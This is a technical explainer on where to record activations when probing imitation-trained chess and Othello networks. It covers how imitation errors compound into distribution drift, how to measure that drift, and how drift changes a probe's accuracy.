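# Where to record activations when probing imitation-trained game players: expert games, the policy's own play, or unfamiliar positions

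## Policies, probes and the three sources of positions

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network represents internally. A researcher records the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some feature of the input from them. Board games suit this method because the rules determine the right answer. If a probe can predict which piece stands on a chess square in games it wasn't trained on, the network's activations contain that information in a form the probe can use.

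A probe's measured accuracy depends on the positions at which the researcher records activations. For a network trained to imitate human games, these positions can come from human games, from the network's own games, or from neither, if they are positions that rarely occur in both. The choice matters because the network reaches different positions in its own games than the people it imitates do in theirs. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from chess and Othello, and few studies directly test a probe on an imitation-trained network's own games.

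### A network, a probe and a label

The running example is the chess network that Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained on 16 million human games from the public chess server Lichess. It is a small GPT, the type of text predictor that underlies chatbots. Its input is a game in ordinary move notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on), one character at a time. It was trained only to predict the next character, without being given a board or the rules.

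Such a network is a *policy*, meaning that it takes a position or a move history and outputs a probability for each possible move. Karvonen's network outputs probabilities for characters, so the probability of a move is the product of the probabilities of its characters. Training a policy by supervised learning to predict the moves in recorded games is called *imitation learning*, or behavior cloning. The literature tends to call the recorded players "experts", although the average Elo rating in Karvonen's games is about 1,690, well below master strength.

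Take the position after 1.d4 d5 2.c4, the Queen's Gambit, in which a white pawn stands on d4. While the network processes this game, each of its layers produces a vector of 512 numbers at every character. These vectors are the *activations*. A linear probe for square $i$ at layer $l$ computes

$$P_{i,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(A_l W_{i,l}),$$

where $A_l$ is the activation vector and $W_{i,l}$ is a matrix of 512 by 13 weights. There are thirteen columns because a square can hold one of six types of piece in either color, or nothing. The multiplication yields thirteen scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Sixty-four such matrices, one per square, read the whole board.

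To train the probe, Karvonen ran the trained network over 10,000 games outside its training data and paired the activations with the true contents of each square. Training the probe adjusts $W$ to raise the probability of the true class, while the network stays fixed. On another 10,000 games, the best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, which leaves about one wrong square in every four positions. For comparison, a probe on an untrained network with random weights reached 74.7%. Part of any such score is easy to get because many squares are empty, and because even a random network preserves some information about the moves it has processed, as *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) notes about Othello.

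Two smaller decisions, the choice of labels and the split between training and test data, also affect what a probe's score means. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe on an Othello network works far better when the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, than when they are "black" and "white". Karvonen adopted this labeling, so with Black to move, a white pawn on d4 counts as an opponent's pawn. Karvonen tested on separate games, as did Nanda and colleagues. Li and colleagues instead split individual pairs of activation and label at random, so nearly identical neighboring positions from one game can land on both sides of the split. This probably inflates the score somewhat.

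The label "white pawn on d4" is a *ground-truth feature*, a property of the position that the rules, an engine or an expert can determine without consulting the network. For piece placement, the rules are enough, because a short program can replay the moves and read off the board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for networks that track the state of a game, likewise treats a move sequence as fixing the board exactly. The program works equally well on a grandmaster game, a game the network played against itself, and a game of random moves. Some other labels are not available for every source of positions. Karvonen also trained a probe to separate players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050, using labels from the game records, but no record supplies a human rating for a game in which the network made the moves.

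### Accuracy is an average over positions

Write $D$ for the distribution from which the test games and positions come, $h$ for one draw from it, $y_i(h)$ for the true content of square $i$ and $\hat y_i(h)$ for the class to which the probe gives the highest probability. The accuracy over squares is then

$$\mathrm{acc}(D) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D}\left[\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i(h) = y_i(h)\}\right],$$

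that is, the share of squares the probe gets right, averaged over draws from $D$. There is no way to compute it without choosing $D$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe gets 99.8% of squares right early in the game and 97% right later on. If the test set holds nine early positions for every late one, the accuracy is 99.5%. If it holds equal numbers, the accuracy is 98.4%, with more than three times as many errors, although the network and the probe are the same. "The probe is 99% accurate" is therefore an incomplete statement until it names the distribution of positions.

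### Where the positions come from

*Demonstration positions* are taken from recorded games of the kind the policy was trained to imitate, as in Karvonen's 20,000 probing games. Even using these positions involves choices about which ones to include. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, a policy that predicts the moves of human players on Lichess. Its test set excludes the first ten moves of each game, which a network can easily memorize, and everything after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds. The Queen's Gambit position after 2.c4 therefore never occurs in that set. Maia-3's training data drew equally on all skill levels, whereas most Lichess games come from mid-level players. A plain download of Lichess games would match neither the training distribution nor the test distribution.

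The positions and moves in a policy's training data sometimes come from different sources. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trains a policy to imitate the moves that Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, chose in positions from human games.

A *rollout* is a game in which the policy chooses its own moves, and the positions in it are *rollout positions*. The policy outputs move probabilities, a rule picks a move from them, the opponent replies, and both moves join the history from which the policy makes its next prediction. Karvonen checked whether the network was merely repeating games from its training data, and found that all 100 games in a sample were new by the tenth turn. This is good evidence against repetition, but it doesn't show that the positions were unusual, since a game between two people is usually new by then too. It also doesn't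 measure how far rollouts drift from the demonstrations as a game goes on.

The policy's own play can produce very different distributions of positions depending on the opponent alone. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) had their chess networks play Black against a White that moved at random, a White that played the network's own preferred legal move, and several adversaries built to provoke mistakes. Karvonen's network played Stockfish, in some games from the normal starting position and in others after 20 random moves.

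A policy that always plays its most probable move against itself from the initial position will play the same game every time, so researchers who want varied rollouts have to add randomness or vary the starting positions. They also need rules for handling illegal moves, which these networks occasionally produce, and for when to stop. Karvonen stopped games at turn 90 because the network's input has room for only about 92 turns.

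*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) is a useful example because it describes all of this explicitly. Hanna trained imitation policies for eight elite grandmasters, withheld every game the eight had played among themselves, and then had the policies play those pairings. Hanna writes the resulting distribution of games as $C(\pi_A, \pi_B)$, where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the two policies and $C$ is the process of play. In this process, only the five most probable legal moves were eligible, and a penalty based on Stockfish's evaluation discouraged the weaker ones. The simulated players could not resign or agree to a draw, so some games presumably continued into positions that the real players would never have reached.

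Hanna compared the simulated games with the real ones using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When a generic elite policy played both sides, the distance between the simulated and real openings averaged about 0.55. But each pair of players had only 25 to 131 real games, and Hanna estimated that samples this small would show a distance of about 0.38 even if the real openings followed the policy's distribution exactly. That leaves some difference, but much less than 0.55 suggests. Policies fitted to the individual players, using whichever of two methods worked better for openings, reduced the distance to 0.44, though the small samples may also explain part of this drop.

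*Off-distribution positions* are rare or absent in both demonstrations and ordinary rollouts. Researchers can produce them by playing random legal moves, placing pieces on the board by hand, or letting an adversary steer the game. The boundary between these positions and rollouts is blurry. The policy still makes half the moves in a game against an adversary, but when the opponent chooses its moves to break the policy, it seems more sensible to class the resulting positions as off-distribution. Karvonen's games after 20 random moves begin off-distribution and continue as rollouts. The label also depends on the policy. Li and colleagues trained one Othello network on 20 million games of random legal moves, so for that network random games are the demonstrations and championship games are unfamiliar.

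### Boards and histories

The Queen's Gambit can arise from 1.d4 d5 2.c4 or from 1.c4 d5 2.d4. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) uses these two move orders to illustrate transposition, which means reaching the same position through different sequences of moves. Whether the move order matters to a probe depends on what the policy takes as input.

A *board-input policy* receives a description of the position. For chess this is often a FEN string, a line of text that lists the pieces, the side to move, the castling rights and a few counters. Given the same description, the network produces the same activations, whatever moves came before. A *history-input policy*, such as Karvonen's, receives the moves. "1.d4 d5 2.c4" and "1.c4 d5 2.d4" put the pieces on the same squares, but the network processes them as different strings, and nothing in its design forces the activations at the end of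 each string to match.

Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, describe the relation with a function $G$ that converts a move history $h$ into a board $G(h)$. The function is many-to-one: each history yields exactly one board, but many histories can yield the same board. For a history-input policy, then, the activation is a function of $h$, while the label for the probe is a function of $G(h)$ alone. The unit of data is a history with a board attached to it. Two collections could contain exactly the same boards in the same proportions and still give a probe different activations to read. (The recording also has to happen at some definite point in the text. Balogh and Jelasity used only the token that completes a move.)

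A network may treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues. They took boards that different random games had reached by different moves, sampled continuations from the network after one history, and checked whether it gave every move in them more than 1% probability after the other history. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, and the network trained on championship games scored 0.00. The test is strict, since a pair of histories scores zero if even one of up to 30 continuations fails. Its boards also came from random games, which are unfamiliar to a championship-trained network, so the zero may exaggerate what happens on ordinary openings. Still, outputs can differ only if activations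 somewhere in the network differ, so the order of the moves clearly affected the activations as well as the output.

The type of input also limits which positions a researcher can use. A board-input policy accepts any arrangement of pieces, but a history-input policy needs a sequence of moves that leads to the arrangement, and for some arrangements no such sequence exists. The type of input also affects which features are worth probing. Probing a board-input network for the piece on d4 does little more than recover its input, so that feature is a serious test mainly for history-input networks, which have to compute the board from the moves.

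Some networks fall in between. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero takes the seven preceding positions as input, as well as the current one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used a version fine-tuned to take only the current board, partly because this made it simpler to construct altered positions.

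Two chess positions can have the same pieces on the same squares and still differ. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), an account of building a chess program on a small budget, points out that castling rights, en passant captures, the fifty-move counter and earlier repetitions can all change which moves are legal or how the game ends. When the program merged positions only if all of these matched, most of the apparent transpositions disappeared, though the games were played by an untrained network and the share in human games may well differ. The Queen's Gambit pair still counts as the same position under the rules. But some software writes an en passant square into the FEN string after every two-square pawn move, which gives c3 for one move order and d3 for the other, so a board-input network would receive two different inputs.

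## How imitation errors carry a policy away from the demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a policy on positions that other players reached. When the policy plays, its own moves help determine which positions come next, so small differences in how it chooses moves lead to different positions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that this breaks supervised learning's standard assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. They showed that the errors compound, and that the policy's shortfall against the expert can grow with the square of the task's length.

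### From single moves to whole games

The result follows from a short argument about total variation distance. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ the imitating policy. For Karvonen's network, the "expert" is the whole population of Lichess players, treated as one policy that chooses each move as often as those players do after the same history. Let $e$ be this distance between $\pi^*(\cdot\mid h)$ and $\hat\pi(\cdot\mid h)$, averaged over the histories $h$ that occur in the demonstrations, and assume for simplicity that the average is the same at every stage of the game.

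Now let $\delta_t$ be the total variation distance between demonstration histories and rollout histories after $t$ moves. All games start from the same position, so $\delta_0 = 0$. To get from $\delta_t$ to $\delta_{t+1}$, imagine a hybrid game in which the expert plays the first $t$ moves and the policy plays the next one. The hybrid games and the demonstrations have the same histories up to that point and differ only in how one move is chosen, so the distance between them is at most $e$. The hybrid games and the rollouts choose that move by the same rule and differ only in the histories before it. The distance between them is at most $\delta_t$, because applying one rule to two distributions cannot move them further apart. Adding the two distances gives

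$$\delta_{t+1} \le \delta_t + e, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \delta_t \le t\,e.$$

An opponent's replies add nothing to this sum as long as the opponent follows the same rule in both kinds of game. Replacing the human opponents with Stockfish changes the distribution further, in a way that $e$ doesn't include. If the policy plays both sides, both sides' moves count toward $t$. The bound also applies to boards, since merging the histories that lead to the same board cannot increase the distance.

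The quadratic growth appears when something is added up over the game. Suppose every decision carries a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a blunder and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of the $t$-th decision can differ between rollouts and demonstrations by at most $te$, so over $T$ decisions the difference is at most

$$e + 2e + \dots + Te = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2} \le e\,T^2.$$

Ross and Bagnell proved the $eT^2$ bound for an expert who has one fixed move in each position. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, extended it to experts who vary their moves, using total variation distance as above. Their proof replaces the expert with the policy one decision at a time. Each replacement adds at most $e$ to the performance gap at that decision and at every later one. The bound grows with the square of $T$ because there are $T$ chances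 to go wrong, and each can affect up to $T$ decisions.

### One percent per move

Rajaraman and colleagues explain the bound using a policy that never returns to the expert's path after leaving it. The first deviation comes at decision $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$, so a share $(1-e)^t$ of games is still on the path after $t$ decisions. Our example uses $e = 0.01$ and a 40-move chess game, in which the policy makes 40 decisions if it plays one side and 80 if it plays both.

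| | 40 decisions | 80 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Games that have left the expert's path | 33% | 55% |
| Upper bound, $te$ | 40% | 80% |
| Average number of decisions from the first deviation onward | 7.2 | 25.3 |
| Upper bound, $eT(T+1)/2$ | 8.2 | 32.4 |

The bounds are higher than the actual values because they count a second deviation in a game that has already left the path. Doubling the length of the game multiplies the average number of affected decisions by 3.5, close to the factor of four that quadratic growth would give. Drift is also more common later in the game. After 80 decisions, 55% of games have left the path, but only 32% of all decisions up to that point come at or after a deviation.

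When the expert has one fixed move in each position, the assumption of no return is exactly true of move histories, because any deviation stays in the record. It is less reasonable for board positions, since a game can transpose back into a familiar one. Whether policies trained on strong games tend to return to familiar positions is an empirical question.

"Leaving the path" is a more abstract idea when the expert's moves vary. If people open with 1.e4 in 60% of games and the policy does so in 61%, then in one game in a hundred the policy plays 1.e4 where the expert would have played something else. Nothing in that game identifies it as the extra one, and the position after 1.e4 is ordinary, so the policy differs from the expert only in how often it plays the move.

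### Why move-matching accuracy does not give e

Papers on imitation policies commonly report how often the policy's preferred move matches the human's. Subtracting this accuracy from one gives $e$ only if the expert always plays the same move in the same position.

Suppose players choose 1.e4 in 60% of games and 1.d4 in the other 40%. A policy that has learned these frequencies perfectly has $e = 0$ at the first move, yet its most probable move matches the human's only 60% of the time. A policy that always plays 1.e4 has the same accuracy but $e = 0.4$. Both policies could come from the same network, the first by sampling from its probabilities and the second by always taking the most probable move. The value of $e$ therefore depends on both the network and the rule for picking moves.

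The policy's log loss on held-out games has a similar problem. This loss is the average of $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gave to the move played. It combines the players' unpredictability with the policy's error, and the two can't be separated from the loss alone. Estimating $e$ directly requires many games that pass through the same position, which are available only for positions in the opening.

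The rate of illegal moves gives a lower bound on $e$. People's recorded moves are all legal, so any probability that a policy gives to illegal moves counts in full toward the distance. Karvonen reports that the larger of two networks makes legal moves 99.8% of the time. If that rate holds in positions from human games, $e$ is at least 0.002. It is presumably much higher, because the network may also choose legal moves that people rarely play.

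Variation among experts also makes the move distribution harder to learn. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that with $A$ possible moves and $N$ observations of a single position, the distance between recorded and true frequencies shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{A/N}$. With 30 legal moves and 3,000 observations, that is around 0.1, up to a constant factor, while one observation is enough if the expert always plays the same move. They also prove that the expected loss in performance from imitation shrinks faster than this. A policy that copies the recorded frequencies will play some moves slightly too often and others too rarely, but these errors cancel when averaged over all the datasets that might have been recorded. They don't cancel for someone probing a particular network, because that network learned from one dataset and its rollouts will reflect whatever errors that dataset happened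 to contain.

### Expert labels on the policy's own positions

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, noted that some problems reach quadratic growth, so no better general bound follows from $e$ alone. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), instead changes where the training positions come from. It starts with ordinary imitation of expert games, then lets the policy play, records the positions it reaches, and asks the expert what to do in each. A new policy trains on these labeled positions and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The expert may also play some of the moves in early rounds, since a poor first policy can spend its time in positions that a better one would never reach. At the end, the researcher keeps the policy that did best in validation.

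This changes the bound because the error is now measured on the policy's own positions. If the policy disagrees with the expert there at a rate $e'$, the extra cost over $T$ decisions is at most $u\,T\,e'$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong move can add to the total cost if the expert plays every move after it. In chess, a wasted pawn move in a quiet position adds little if a strong player takes over, while giving away the queen may be impossible to repair. When the expert can recover within a few moves, $u$ stays roughly constant as games get longer, and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. When recovery is impossible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

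With $e' = 0.01$, $T = 80$ and $u = 1$, the new bound is 0.8, compared with 64 for $eT^2$. This comparison may make DAgger look somewhat better than it is, because it gives $e$ and $e'$ the same value even though they are averages over different positions. Matching the expert may be harder in the awkward positions the policy has created, so $e'$ could be well above $e$. Ross and colleagues' full guarantee therefore depends on how well the best available policy can do on all the positions collected during training.

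DAgger limits how much drift harms performance, but the policy's games may still differ from the expert's. The algorithm ensures that the policy has trained on the kinds of positions it reaches, which requires an expert who can label any position on demand. Stockfish can do this for a policy that imitates Stockfish, but nobody can ask the players in a Lichess archive what they would have done in positions they never faced. Karvonen's network learned only from recorded games, so the DAgger guarantee doesn't apply to it.

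### When longer games make things worse

Rajaraman and colleagues point out a weakness in Ross and Bagnell's worst case. In that example, a policy with error $e$ incurs the quadratic penalty, but a learner need not end up with that policy. Behavior cloning makes no errors on the example after a single demonstration.

Rajaraman and colleagues then constructed a harder environment. Every state has one correct action, which leads to a new state drawn from a fixed distribution, and any other action can lead to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the episode. After $N$ demonstrations some states are still unseen, and a learner that reaches one of them has to guess. They prove that with $S$ states, every learning method loses on the order of $S T^2/N$ in an environment of this kind.

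Querying the expert during play doesn't help. Once the learner is in the dead end, the expert has nothing useful to teach, so the learner learns most by following the expert's advice at every step, which only produces another demonstration. This is compatible with the DAgger guarantee, because the learner can't recover from even one wrong action here and $u$ grows with $T$.

Taken literally, the result is of little use for chess, because chess has so many more positions than any collection has games that $S T^2/N$ exceeds the largest possible loss. The construction also prevents the learner from inferring anything about one state from another, which neural networks are supposed to do well. The result is still useful for showing that expert labels are valuable to the extent that mistakes can be repaired.

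Rajaraman and colleagues show that a learner who also knows the rules, meaning how each action changes the state, can reduce the growth from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$ for a deterministic expert. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that this growth rate is the best possible in general. The rules of chess are known, but the next position also depends on the opponent, and a network trained only to predict moves doesn't use the rules to plan a way back to positions like those in the demonstrations.

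A more optimistic analysis comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They study behavior cloning with log loss, the usual objective for networks that predict the next token. Suppose that training chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies, that the expert's policy is in the set, and that there are $n$ expert games. Their bound on the Hellinger distance, a close relative of total variation distance, implies that with probability at least $1-\eta$,

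$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{expert games},\ \text{policy games}) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\eta)}{n}}.$$

The length of the game doesn't appear on the right-hand side. This is consistent with $\delta_t \le te$, which describes how a given per-move error accumulates, whereas Foster and colleagues consider how large an error training is likely to leave. The log losses of the moves in a game add up to the log loss of the whole game, so log loss penalizes errors at the level of whole games. If the total stays under a fixed limit, the average error per move has to fall as games get longer.

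Foster and colleagues also show why the change of distribution needn't carry a penalty when the expert always plays the same move in a given position. The probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a game is the same whether it is measured on the expert's games or the policy's, because the two play identically until they first disagree.

The penalty for longer games disappears only under certain conditions. The policy must use the same weights at every move, or something similar, so that a longer game doesn't add parameters to learn. The total score of a game must also stay within a fixed range, as it does when only the result matters. If every move can add to the score, the bound on how far the policy's total can fall below the expert's grows in proportion to $T$ for an expert who always plays the same move in a given position. For an expert whose choices vary,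 the number of games needed to reach a given performance can grow with $T^2$ in the worst case. Under the same conditions, Foster and colleagues find that interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on log-loss behavior cloning in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between policy and expert stayed flat or narrowed slightly as episodes grew longer.

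Karvonen's training meets some of these conditions. It used log loss, though over characters instead of moves, and a transformer applies the same weights throughout a game. But it probably doesn't meet the condition that the expert's policy is in the set, because the expert is a crowd of players of different strengths, and a network with 50 million parameters is unlikely to reproduce their move frequencies exactly in every position. If it can't, some error per move will remain however many games it trains on, and that error can accumulate as in the first derivation. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies when interactive methods can avoid compounding errors in this case without an impractical amount of computation.

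### Why the exponential results concern robots more than chess

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a much more pessimistic result for systems in which an action is a set of real numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints. When a smooth, deterministic imitator acts on its own, its error can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the system naturally damps small disturbances. The proof uses two possible systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Imitating the expert closely in one makes the other unstable, so small errors multiply.

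In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyze two remedies: committing to several actions at a time without checking the state in between, and adding noise to the expert's actions while collecting demonstrations.

These results don't carry over directly to board games. A robot's action will almost never equal the expert's to the last decimal, so the total variation distance between two deterministic policies is typically 1 at every step and $te$ is uninformative. The analysis has to use the size of the error instead, which the system can amplify. A chess move either matches the expert's or doesn't, and a learner can estimate how often it matches. Simchowitz and colleagues use chess as an example of the discrete setting, in which compounding is at most polynomial. That limit applies to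 the probability of reaching a different position, but not to how different the position will be, and one changed move can alter everything that follows.

### New games and unusual games

Karvonen's count of new games, 100 out of 100 by the tenth turn, implies little about drift, because a policy that imitated the players perfectly could produce the same count. As a rough calculation, if players had three equally likely choices at each of the 20 individual moves in ten turns, there would be about 3.5 billion possible openings. The 16 million training games would cover less than half a percent of them, so a perfect imitator would produce a new game nearly every time. With two choices at each move, there would be only about a million openings, and almost every game would be a repeat. Real openings are far less uniform than this, so the rate of new games expected without drift has to be estimated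 from data.

One can compare the rollouts with a random sample of held-out human games by finding the share of each that no longer match any training game after each move. If all the human games are also new by turn ten, the count of 100 new rollouts out of 100 is no evidence of drift. If 10% of the human games still match a training game at that point, the count does suggest some drift, because without drift we would expect about ten of the 100 rollouts to match.

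A policy can also drift from the demonstrations without reaching unfamiliar positions. If it always plays its most probable move, it may follow the same popular opening in every game. Its early positions would each appear many thousands of times in the training data, but its distribution of openings would be very far from the players'.

### Measuring drift

The most direct way to measure drift is to train a classifier to distinguish demonstration positions from rollout positions at the same move number. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$, where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If a classifier gets a share $a$ right on new games, the distance is therefore at least $2a - 1$, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 70% after 20 moves would put the distance at 0.4 or more. By the bound $\delta_t \le te$,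 the policy's error would have to average at least 0.02 per move, provided that the opponents were comparable. This gives a lower limit on $e$ without requiring the experts' move probabilities.

If a classifier does poorly at telling the policy's games from the human games, a better one might still succeed. If it does very well, it may have found something trivial, such as a difference in how two programs write down checks. A useful control is to run the same procedure on two random halves of the human games, where accuracy should be close to 50%. As with probes, the training and test data should come from separate games. A classifier that reads only boards will miss differences in move order that a policy with move history as input could detect.

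Another method is to score games by their likelihood under a reference model, a separate network trained on human games. If the reference reproduced the experts' probabilities exactly, then the average over rollouts of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\hat\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the move played after history $h_t$, would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between rollouts and demonstrations, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The sum also shows at which moves the difference builds up. The probabilities in the numerator have to include the rule for picking moves, such as any restriction to legal ones. In practice the reference model has errors of its own, and they are likely to be largest in the strange positions where its judgment matters most.

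Drift can also raise the likelihood of a policy's games. A policy that always plays the most popular move will produce games that score as more probable than human games, although no group of people plays like that. Rollout scores should therefore be compared with the whole range of scores for held-out human games, and both unusually high and unusually low scores should count as drift.

Simple statistics by move number take less computation and are easier to interpret. A researcher can compare the amount of material on the board, the number of legal moves, or the share of games still in progress. Each is a function of the game, so a difference in its distribution is a lower bound on the difference between the games themselves. Two sets of games can still agree on material and differ in almost everything else. Game length needs care because human games and rollouts often end under different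 rules. By move 60, the human sample contains only games that neither player has resigned, so a difference in material may come from the ending rules even if the policy chooses its moves exactly as people do.

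## Why a probe's accuracy changes when the positions change

After $t$ decisions, the total variation distance between a policy's rollouts and the demonstrations can be as large as $te$. A probe trained on demonstrations and applied to rollouts will therefore receive histories from the demonstrations in different proportions, along with some that the demonstrations don't contain. The total variation distance bounds how much accuracy the probe can lose, but the bound is usually too loose to be reassuring.

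### The transfer bound

Keep the network and the probe fixed. For any history, the probe's answer is either right or wrong, so "the probe is wrong" is an event like any other, and its probability can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. If $D$ and $R$ are the distributions of demonstration and rollout histories after $t$ decisions, it follows that

$$\mathrm{err}_R \le \mathrm{err}_D + \mathrm{TV}(D,R) \le \mathrm{err}_D + te.$$

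The bound also holds for the share of squares that a board probe gets wrong, because that share always lies between 0 and 1.

Karvonen's best board probe got 0.4% of squares wrong on human games. If it does equally well on positions 40 decisions into human games, and the policy has $e = 0.01$, the drift could be 0.4, and the bound allows an error of up to 40.4% on rollouts. That is worse than the 25.3% error of Karvonen's probe on an untrained network.

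The bound is so high because it allows for the worst case on every new history. With a drift of 0.4, 60% of the rollouts can be matched with demonstrations, and these add at most 0.4 percentage points to the error. The other 40% add 40 points only if the probe gets all 64 squares wrong in every one of them. If it got 25.3% of squares wrong there, the total error would be at most 10.5%, and if it got 1% wrong, at most 0.8%. The drift alone doesn't show which of these figures is closest.

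Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a similar bound and point out two problems with it. Finite samples can't give an accurate estimate of the distance for arbitrary distributions, and the distance covers every possible event, including many that have nothing to do with the classifier's mistakes. Their tighter bound for two-valued labels is

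$$\mathrm{err}_R \le \mathrm{err}_D + \Delta + \lambda.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of probes of the chosen type, between how often the two probes disagree on $D$ and how often they disagree on $R$. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error on $D$ and $R$ that any single probe of that type achieves. If no probe works well on both, $\lambda$ is large and the bound is weak, however similar the distributions are.

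*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, suggests training a classifier to tell two data sources apart, as a practical proxy for the distance between them. The paper tests this with a part-of-speech tagger trained on financial news and applied to biomedical abstracts. With the original word features, a linear classifier separated the two sources with about 95% accuracy, and the tagger got 25% of the biomedical words wrong. After a random projection to 200 dimensions, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 56%, but the tagger's error rose to 56% because the projection had also removed much of the information useful for tagging. A probe can thus do tolerably well on activations that are easy to tell apart from its training data, and badly on ones that aren't.

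### The same activation with a different label

A history determines both the activation and the label, so the probability of a label given the history is 0 or 1 and is the same in demonstrations and rollouts. But the probability of a label given the *activation* can differ between the two, because the network may have discarded some information from the history.

Take the feature "White has castled" and a second feature, "a white rook stands on f1". Castling kingside puts a rook on f1, so the two often go together. They disagree if White castles queenside, or castles kingside and then moves the rook to e1, or brings a rook to f1 without castling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they agree in 95% of demonstration positions and 80% of rollout positions. Suppose also that White has castled in half the positions of each kind, and that a castled king without the rook is as common as the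 rook without a castled king. (In real games the agreement is probably lower, since moving the rook to e1 is so common.)

Suppose a network's activations record whether a rook is on f1 but nothing else about castling. White has castled in 95% of the demonstration positions whose activations indicate a rook on f1, but in only 80% of such positions from rollouts. A probe that predicts castling whenever they do will therefore fall from 95% to 80% accuracy on these positions, although the network processes every history exactly as before.

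Ordinary corrections for *covariate shift* don't help here because they assume that only the frequency of inputs changes, not the probability of each label given the input. Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, include this condition in the definition of sample-bias correction. The condition holds for histories but not for the activations in our example. Half the activations indicate a rook on f1 in both sources, so a correction based on how common each activation is would leave the training data unchanged. A classifier trained on these activations to separate rollouts from demonstrations would do no better than chance, so it wouldn't detect the problem.

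Ben-David and colleagues' earlier paper gives the formal version. If a representation maps two inputs with different labels to the same vector, the vector no longer determines the label. The probability of each label is then an average over the inputs that share the vector, weighted by how common each input is. The problem is less clear-cut in a real network, because two chess histories will rarely produce exactly the same 512 numbers. But a linear probe reads only a few weighted sums of those numbers, and histories with different labels can easily produce similar sums.

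### Reweighting demonstrations or labeling rollouts

One can correct for the change at the level of histories. *Importance weighting* estimates the probe's error on rollouts from demonstrations, by counting each history in proportion to how much more common it is in rollouts:

$$\mathrm{err}_R = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim D}\big[w(h)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{probe wrong on } h\}\big], \qquad w(h) = \frac{R(h)}{D(h)} = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\hat\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}{\pi^*(a_k\mid h_k)}.$$

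The product runs over the policy's decisions, and the opponent's moves cancel if the opponent follows the same rule in both kinds of game. In the castling example, histories in which the two features disagree are four times as common in rollouts as in demonstrations, so their average weight is 4. The rook probe is wrong on all of these histories, which make up 5% of demonstrations. Multiplying by the weight gives $5\% \times 4 = 20\%$, which is the correct rollout error.

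This works only if every history the policy can reach has some chance of occurring in the demonstrations. Illegal moves never occur there, so demonstrations can't represent rollouts that contain them. The formula also requires the experts' move probabilities $\pi^*$, which are hard to estimate beyond the opening.

Even when the probabilities are known exactly, the weights vary widely in long games because each weight is a product of the ratios at every decision. If the squared ratio at each decision averages $1+c$ under the expert's play, regardless of the earlier history, then the squared weight after $t$ decisions averages $(1+c)^t$. Dividing the number of games by $(1+c)^t$ gives a rough effective sample size.

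The value of $c$ depends on which moves the policy's errors affect, as well as on $e$. Suppose that the experts choose between two moves 60% and 40% of the time, and the policy 61% and 39%. Then $e = 0.01$, and the average squared weight after 80 decisions is only 1.03. Now suppose instead that the experts play one of the moves 0.1% of the time and the policy plays it 1.1% of the time. The error is still $e = 0.01$, but the average squared weight is about 45 after 40 decisions and about 2,000 after 80. A sample of 10,000 games would then be worth roughly 220 games after 40 decisions and five after 80, because a few demonstrations containing the rare moves would determine almost the whole estimate.

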